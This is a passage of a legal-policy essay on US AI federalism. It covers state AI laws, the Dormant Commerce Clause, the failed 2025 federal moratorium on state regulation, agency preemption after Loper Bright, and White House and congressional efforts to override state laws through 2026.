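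Events have also weakened the claim that the federal government had decided against regulating models. By May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before their release, after Anthropic's Mythos model changed its thinking (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026, *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?*). If Congress had barred state safety laws in 2024 because there seemed to be no national appetite for regulating models, it would have written into law a judgement that lasted about two years. Ball and Rozenshtein can reply that the federal government did respond once the danger became clearer, and that it is better placed than California to assess a model's effect on national security. They are probably right about national security. That supports giving the federal government the leading role in testing models, but it is a weaker reason to stop a state from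 requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

### Whether the Constitution stops the states

At the time of the podcast, Rozenshtein did not think SB 1047 was unconstitutional, and Rubenstein agrees that states have wide room to regulate AI where no federal law prevents it. The main remaining limit on state economic regulation is the Dormant Commerce Clause, under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Businesses often turn to it after they fail to persuade Congress.

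The Supreme Court ruled on such a challenge in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around, wherever farmers had raised them. The producers argued that the law in effect regulated farms in other states and that out-of-state businesses would bear its costs, but the Court ruled against them.

Colorado's AI Act, which Polis signed in 2024, shows how the ruling might apply to AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Companies doing business in Colorado that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them also had to assess each system's likely effects. The act presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they followed a recognised standard,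 such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026.

Suppose a company in Texas sells hiring software to an employer in Denver. To comply with Colorado's act, it tests the software for bias, and because it sells a single version, customers in Ohio also get the resulting changes. Before 2023, the company might have argued that this effect outside Colorado was enough to make the act unconstitutional. In *National Pork*, the Court refused to strike down state laws automatically because of such effects. The Texas company can stop selling in Colorado, just as a pork producer can stop selling in California. Colorado would have a much weaker case if it tried to regulate companies that did no business there.

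The company could argue instead that the act's burden on interstate commerce was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The judge would have to weigh the cost of testing software against the value of preventing unfair rejections. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion in *National Pork*, thought courts had no principled way to make such comparisons and should leave them to legislators. Rubenstein agrees and expects judges to use this test sparingly.

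States should not take too much comfort from that, because a majority of the justices kept the test. Four would have let the producers' case continue, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with them that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. She voted against the producers because she did not think a court could weigh that burden against California's moral objection to cruelty. An AI company might persuade her that the benefits of an AI law are easier to measure, especially if it could show that several states' demands conflicted.

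A claim of discrimination would probably fail. Colorado's act applied the same duties to a developer in Boulder as to one in San Francisco. If most developers are elsewhere, out-of-state developers will pay most of the cost, but that was also true of the pork producers. Colorado's law would be vulnerable if it exempted local companies or regulated only those from other states. Rubenstein likes this test because legislators can understand it in advance and draft their laws to pass it.

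The Dormant Commerce Clause is therefore a modest obstacle to a carefully drafted state law. Free speech protections may be a bigger obstacle to laws about what AI systems produce, as California found with its deepfake law.

### Three models of AI federalism

Rubenstein sketches three ways the states and the federal government might share AI policy. He calls the present arrangement "AI federalism by default", in which Congress does little, states fill the gaps and courts settle the disputes. He thinks this is the most likely future, but finds it hard to embrace fully because it is haphazard.

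Under "AI federalism by design", Congress would plan how the federal government and the states divide the work. It could set national standards and leave states free to go further, or pay states to help carry out a federal programme. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* proposes something similar, with a national minimum for dangers such as threats to national security and room for states to experiment above it. Rubenstein sees value in such plans but thinks a large one is unlikely soon, because the disagreements that prevent a national AI law would also affect the design of a joint programme.

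In the 2024 podcast, he described only these two models. The article adds a third, "dynamic AI federalism", which he prefers. Under this model, states would sometimes work with the federal government and sometimes oppose it, and all of them would expect to keep changing the rules. Legislatures could give AI laws expiry dates, require regular reviews and set up teams to respond quickly to new problems.

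He values the friction this would cause. If Colorado makes a company assess its software for bias, people in other states may benefit as well. Companies may find they can comply with a rule they had called impossible. A patchwork of state laws can also push the industry to accept a compromise in Congress that it would otherwise have blocked. Even a state that takes part in a federal programme can help by resisting it. For instance, if it finds the federal standards for testing new AI products unworkable, its complaints may lead the federal government to improve them.

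The model suits a technology that changes as fast as AI, but Rubenstein is vague about how much friction is too much. He admits that constant change can unsettle markets and keep new companies out, yet he gives no way to tell a useful conflict from a wasteful one. Expiry dates and reviews would help only if legislators used them to examine what a law had done. Colorado's postponement was a course correction of a sort, but it came before the law took effect, so legislators still did not know whether the law would reduce discrimination.

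## When Washington can override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. House Republicans had put this moratorium in a huge budget bill. The moratorium barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without putting federal rules in their place. A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium's backers could avoid a filibuster. The moratorium also drew little attention. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, said later that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

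Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of new federal broadband funds, so a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it accepted the money. Senators also shortened the ban to five years, renamed it a "temporary pause" and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that don't single out AI, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

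Despite the changes, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, who had openly opposed it, cast the only vote to keep it, reportedly by mistake. Rubenstein lists 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators, the Republican Governors Association, labour unions and civil rights groups among the provision's opponents.

### Whether Congress can simply forbid state regulation

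Rubenstein had argued on 29 May that the House version was probably unconstitutional, in *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, an article for the legal website Just Security. He accepts that Congress can regulate AI as part of interstate commerce, but objects that the moratorium regulated the states instead. Under the anticommandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court bases on the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate private parties but may not order states to pass laws or refrain from passing them.

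Rubenstein relies on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which concerned a federal statute that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The Court held that this ban was an order to state legislatures and could not count as preemption, because it gave private people no rights and placed no duties on them. Rubenstein says the same of the moratorium, which restricted states but gave AI companies no rights or duties. He adds that a strong national interest cannot make such a law valid, because the prohibition on such orders is absolute and courts do not weigh it against other goals.

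The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a difficulty for Rubenstein's argument. It forbids states to enforce laws on airlines' rates, routes or services, so its wording, like the moratorium's, is addressed to states. In *Murphy* the Court still treated the Act as valid, because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits. Rubenstein answers that airlines remained under an extensive federal scheme, while no federal framework governed AI companies. He concludes that the moratorium was "not a close case".

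The constitutional question was closer than that. The betting statute stopped states from lifting a restriction, so it gave private people no new freedom. The moratorium would have freed companies from state rules, as the airline statute did, so a court could more easily have read it as giving them a right. Congress has passed narrower bans of this type. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax in their place, and it later made the ban permanent. Rubenstein's best reply is that if every ban on state regulation implied a private right, Congress could avoid the anticommandeering doctrine whenever it liked. He can also point to the moratorium's breadth. LawAI calls it "completely unprecedented" because bans of similar scope, such as the one on state requirements for medical devices, came with detailed federal regulation, though a court might still uphold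 a law without precedent.

Rubenstein also concedes that Congress could satisfy *Murphy* by giving companies an explicit right to engage in an activity, so a short clause entitling them to develop and sell AI free of state regulation might have fixed the moratorium's defect. He argues that the doctrine is more than a drafting exercise because it forces Congress to deliberate and answer for its choices. That may be true, but a majority willing to pass the moratorium would probably have been willing to add the clause.

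Under the Senate's version, a state could keep its AI laws by refusing the money, so the legal question was instead whether the condition on the money was fair.

### The case for a "learning period"

The moratorium grew out of a 2024 proposal by Adam Thierer, who also testified on Colorado's law. He wanted a temporary "learning period" in which neither the federal government nor the states would adopt new AI rules. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* supports the idea, arguing that existing laws already apply to AI and that it is too early to say AI needs different ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) adds that a pause would keep state laws from diverging while Congress worked on a national framework.

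Rubenstein doubts that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would make Congress wiser. He thinks Congress would learn more by watching which state laws worked. Thierer's side can answer that even without new rules, lawsuits under ordinary law would show which harms occur and whether courts can handle them. That answer holds only if those lawsuits can go ahead, and Rubenstein feared that the House version of the pause might block even negligence and fraud claims involving AI. The Senate's exemption for generally applicable laws addressed much of this concern. But neither version required Congress to act when the pause ended, so companies that liked it would have had good reason to lobby for another.

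National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) argues from the history of the Articles of Confederation, when separate state trade rules set the states against one another and James Madison complained about it to Thomas Jefferson. The framers responded by giving Congress the power to regulate commerce. That history supports passing a national AI law more than it supports banning state laws without one.

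### What Congress may do instead

The Hiring Algorithms Act, the imaginary state law that makes employers test their screening software for bias and publish the results, shows that whether federal law overrides a state law depends heavily on how Congress writes its statute.

| What Congress enacts | Effect on the state's hiring act | Is it constitutional, on Rubenstein's account? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on state regulation of hiring software, and nothing else | Congress tries to block it | Probably not |
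| A federal test for hiring software, with a ban on extra state tests | Federal law displaces it | Yes |
| A federal test that applies unless the state runs a programme meeting federal standards | The state can join the programme or leave the job to Washington | Yes |
| Grants for states that adopt the federal test | The state can refuse the money and keep its act | Yes, if the conditions are clear, related to the grant and not coercive |

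The last two are forms of cooperative federalism, in which states choose to help carry out a federal programme. The limit on coercion is the hardest to apply. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it refused to let the federal government press states to expand Medicaid by threatening all of their Medicaid funding, which could exceed a tenth of a state's budget. Threatening to withhold a grant for testing AI would fall well below that level, but threatening all of a state's research, education and transport money might not.

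Rubenstein suggests several smaller programmes. Congress could let state attorneys general enforce a federal AI statute, so that they might bring a case when federal officials ignored a violation. It could also pay states to test AI systems for safety, or forbid police to spend federal grants on drones with facial recognition. Some states have set up "sandboxes", where companies try out products under relaxed rules and official supervision, and Congress could coordinate them so that states learned from each other's failures. None of this would give industry the single national rule it wants unless Congress also set a ceiling on what states could require, which Rubenstein accepts that Congress may do.

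### Why agencies have trouble displacing state law

If Congress is deadlocked, a uniform rule may have to come from a federal agency. Under Rubenstein's test, an agency's rule can displace state law only if it is valid and binding. Two recent changes in the law have made it harder for an agency to prove that Congress authorised such a rule.

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's experience, and they must respect Congress's choice to leave a decision to the agency.

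The major questions doctrine is stricter. A court first asks whether the agency is claiming a power of great economic or political importance, partly by checking whether the agency has claimed such a power before. If the power is that important, the agency must show that Congress clearly authorised the action. When the Supreme Court struck down President Biden's student loan forgiveness in 2023, it cited 80 bills on the subject as a sign of the issue's importance. Anyone challenging an AI rule could cite even more bills on AI. Continued debate in Congress without legislation therefore makes it harder for agencies to act on AI under older statutes.

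Rubenstein sees an early example in the Federal Election Commission, whose members had shown rare bipartisan support for regulating political deepfakes. He says that effort collapsed because of the end of *Chevron* and the threat of long litigation. His warning is less persuasive for a narrow rule in a field that Congress has clearly assigned to an agency, such as a Food and Drug Administration rule on medical software. He accepts that such a rule might not count as major.

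Companies that defeat a federal AI rule in court may end up paying more to comply with state laws. Rubenstein imagines an agency that requires safety tests for high-risk AI and a group of companies that persuades a court to strike the rule down. Suppose the federal test would have cost each company $200,000 a year, and three states then require separate tests at $150,000 each. Every company that sells in all three now pays $450,000. The federal rule might have displaced the state ones, but it is now void, and the agency cannot issue a similar rule until Congress gives it the power. The companies lose money by winning only if the federal rule would have limited what states could demand. If it had only set a minimum, they would have paid for the federal test as well as the state ones, so winning the lawsuit saved them money.

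Rubenstein once made a more radical argument in *The Paradox of Administrative Preemption* (2015). The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and "Laws". If an agency's rule is a law in this sense, the agency is exercising a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. If it isn't, the rule shouldn't displace state law.

Justice Clarence Thomas quoted this argument in a concurring opinion in *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court case about Roundup's missing cancer warning. Thomas wrote only for himself, and he also joined the majority opinion, which held that federal law blocked the state claim. He thought that as long as courts treat agency action as law, states should probably not make companies do the opposite of what an agency requires.

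*Durnell* shows that agencies can still displace state law now that *Chevron* has been overruled. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Monsanto, Loper Bright, and Preemption* (2026) explains that John Durnell, who sued Monsanto after developing cancer, relied on *Loper Bright* to argue that the company must find statutory text giving the Environmental Protection Agency the final word on labels. The majority rejected the claim that the agency had exceeded its authority, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). But the pesticide statute contains an express preemption clause, and Congress has not passed a similar one for AI in general.

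### Pressure from the White House

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. In it, the administration told the Office of Management and Budget to limit "AI-related" funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules, and the Federal Communications Commission to look for state AI laws that interfered with the commission's work. Rubenstein replied within days in *The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, also for Just Security. He argued that the communications statute gives the commission no authority over AI, and that only Congress can attach new conditions to the money it appropriates. The plan also never defined "burdensome" or said which funds were at risk. A state that regulated AI in hiring might lose an unrelated transport grant for improving traffic flow.

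He also wrote that the 99 to 1 vote left "no doubt" that Congress opposed such conditions. A recorded vote is better evidence than a bill that never reached the floor, but the senators rejected one particular text, and some may have disliked only its length or its place in a budget bill. His stronger argument, which doesn't depend on their motives, is that an agency has no power to consider a state's AI laws when it hands out money unless a statute allows it.

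Rubenstein saw a contradiction in a plan that promoted "American values" in AI while discouraging states from legislating on the values of their own residents. He presented another article, *AI Culture Wars: Who Decides?*, at Emory Law School in April 2026. The University of Kansas School of Law lists it as forthcoming this year in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*.

Republicans tried again in late 2025 to pass a ban on state AI laws, this time in the annual defence bill. After that attempt failed, the White House revived a draft executive order, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy*. President Trump signed the order in December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and encouraged agencies to consider withholding money from states with "onerous" ones, as Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause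 After Pataki and Paxton* describes. The department announced an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026.

The order displaced no state law under Rubenstein's test, because it bound only federal officials, but it still affected state legislation. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened. An AI liability bill in Missouri met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband money. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, call this approach "managed federalism". Rubenstein had predicted in July 2025 that vague threats would deter some states in advance. His legal objections help only states willing to risk the money and sue.

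The task force's first major case was in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the suit against the state two weeks later. That same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. By June state legislators had advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower one. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts this as a victory for the task force. In practice it was, but Colorado had stopped defending enforcement before the judge acted, so the case is weak evidence of how a state that fought back would fare.

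### What Congress might pass

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". In *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, his third article on the subject for Just Security, Rubenstein argues that such a law would be a bad bargain and hard for courts to apply, though he doesn't claim it would be unconstitutional.

Under the Dormant Commerce Clause, courts weigh a state law's burden against its local benefits. Rubenstein reads the White House proposal as counting only the burden on AI. A judge might disagree, reasoning that whether a burden is "undue" depends on its purpose. Congress could settle the question in one sentence, and Rubenstein's advice to do so is sound under either reading.

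The proposal would also spare generally applicable laws, and his criticism of this exemption is stronger. The Hiring Algorithms Act enforces an old rule against discrimination, which applies to everyone, with a test that applies only to AI. The White House did not say whether the rule or the test should determine if such a law is spared. General laws may also fail to cover AI. In lawsuits over suicides and violence, chatbot companies have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. If courts agree and Congress has barred laws written for AI, a state could do little to fill the gap.

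The White House also wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Rubenstein objects that many harms begin with choices made in development, and that the proposal offered few federal duties in exchange, nearly all of them on child safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) is more favorable. It says that after the moratorium's defeat, a consensus had formed that Congress should not override state laws without a national framework, and that the White House had begun to supply one. The framework improved on the 2025 House bill, but it would be a weak replacement for state laws on hiring, lending or medical care because it does not address those subjects.

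In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, but not those that apply to activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes that it also covered the governance of frontier models and protected whistleblowers. Because the draft paired limits on states with rules for private companies, it was much safer under *Murphy* than the moratorium. It would probably have overridden a state rule requiring developers to audit their training data before release, but not the hiring act, since employers test software already in use. Rubenstein had warned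 in March that this line would be hard to draw, especially for AI agents that keep changing after release.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the publication Transformer (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

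These proposals, none of which has become law, are close to the federal minimum that Rubenstein recommends. Any of them would give an agency the clear authority that courts now demand. Companies would still face differing state laws, which the moratorium was meant to prevent.
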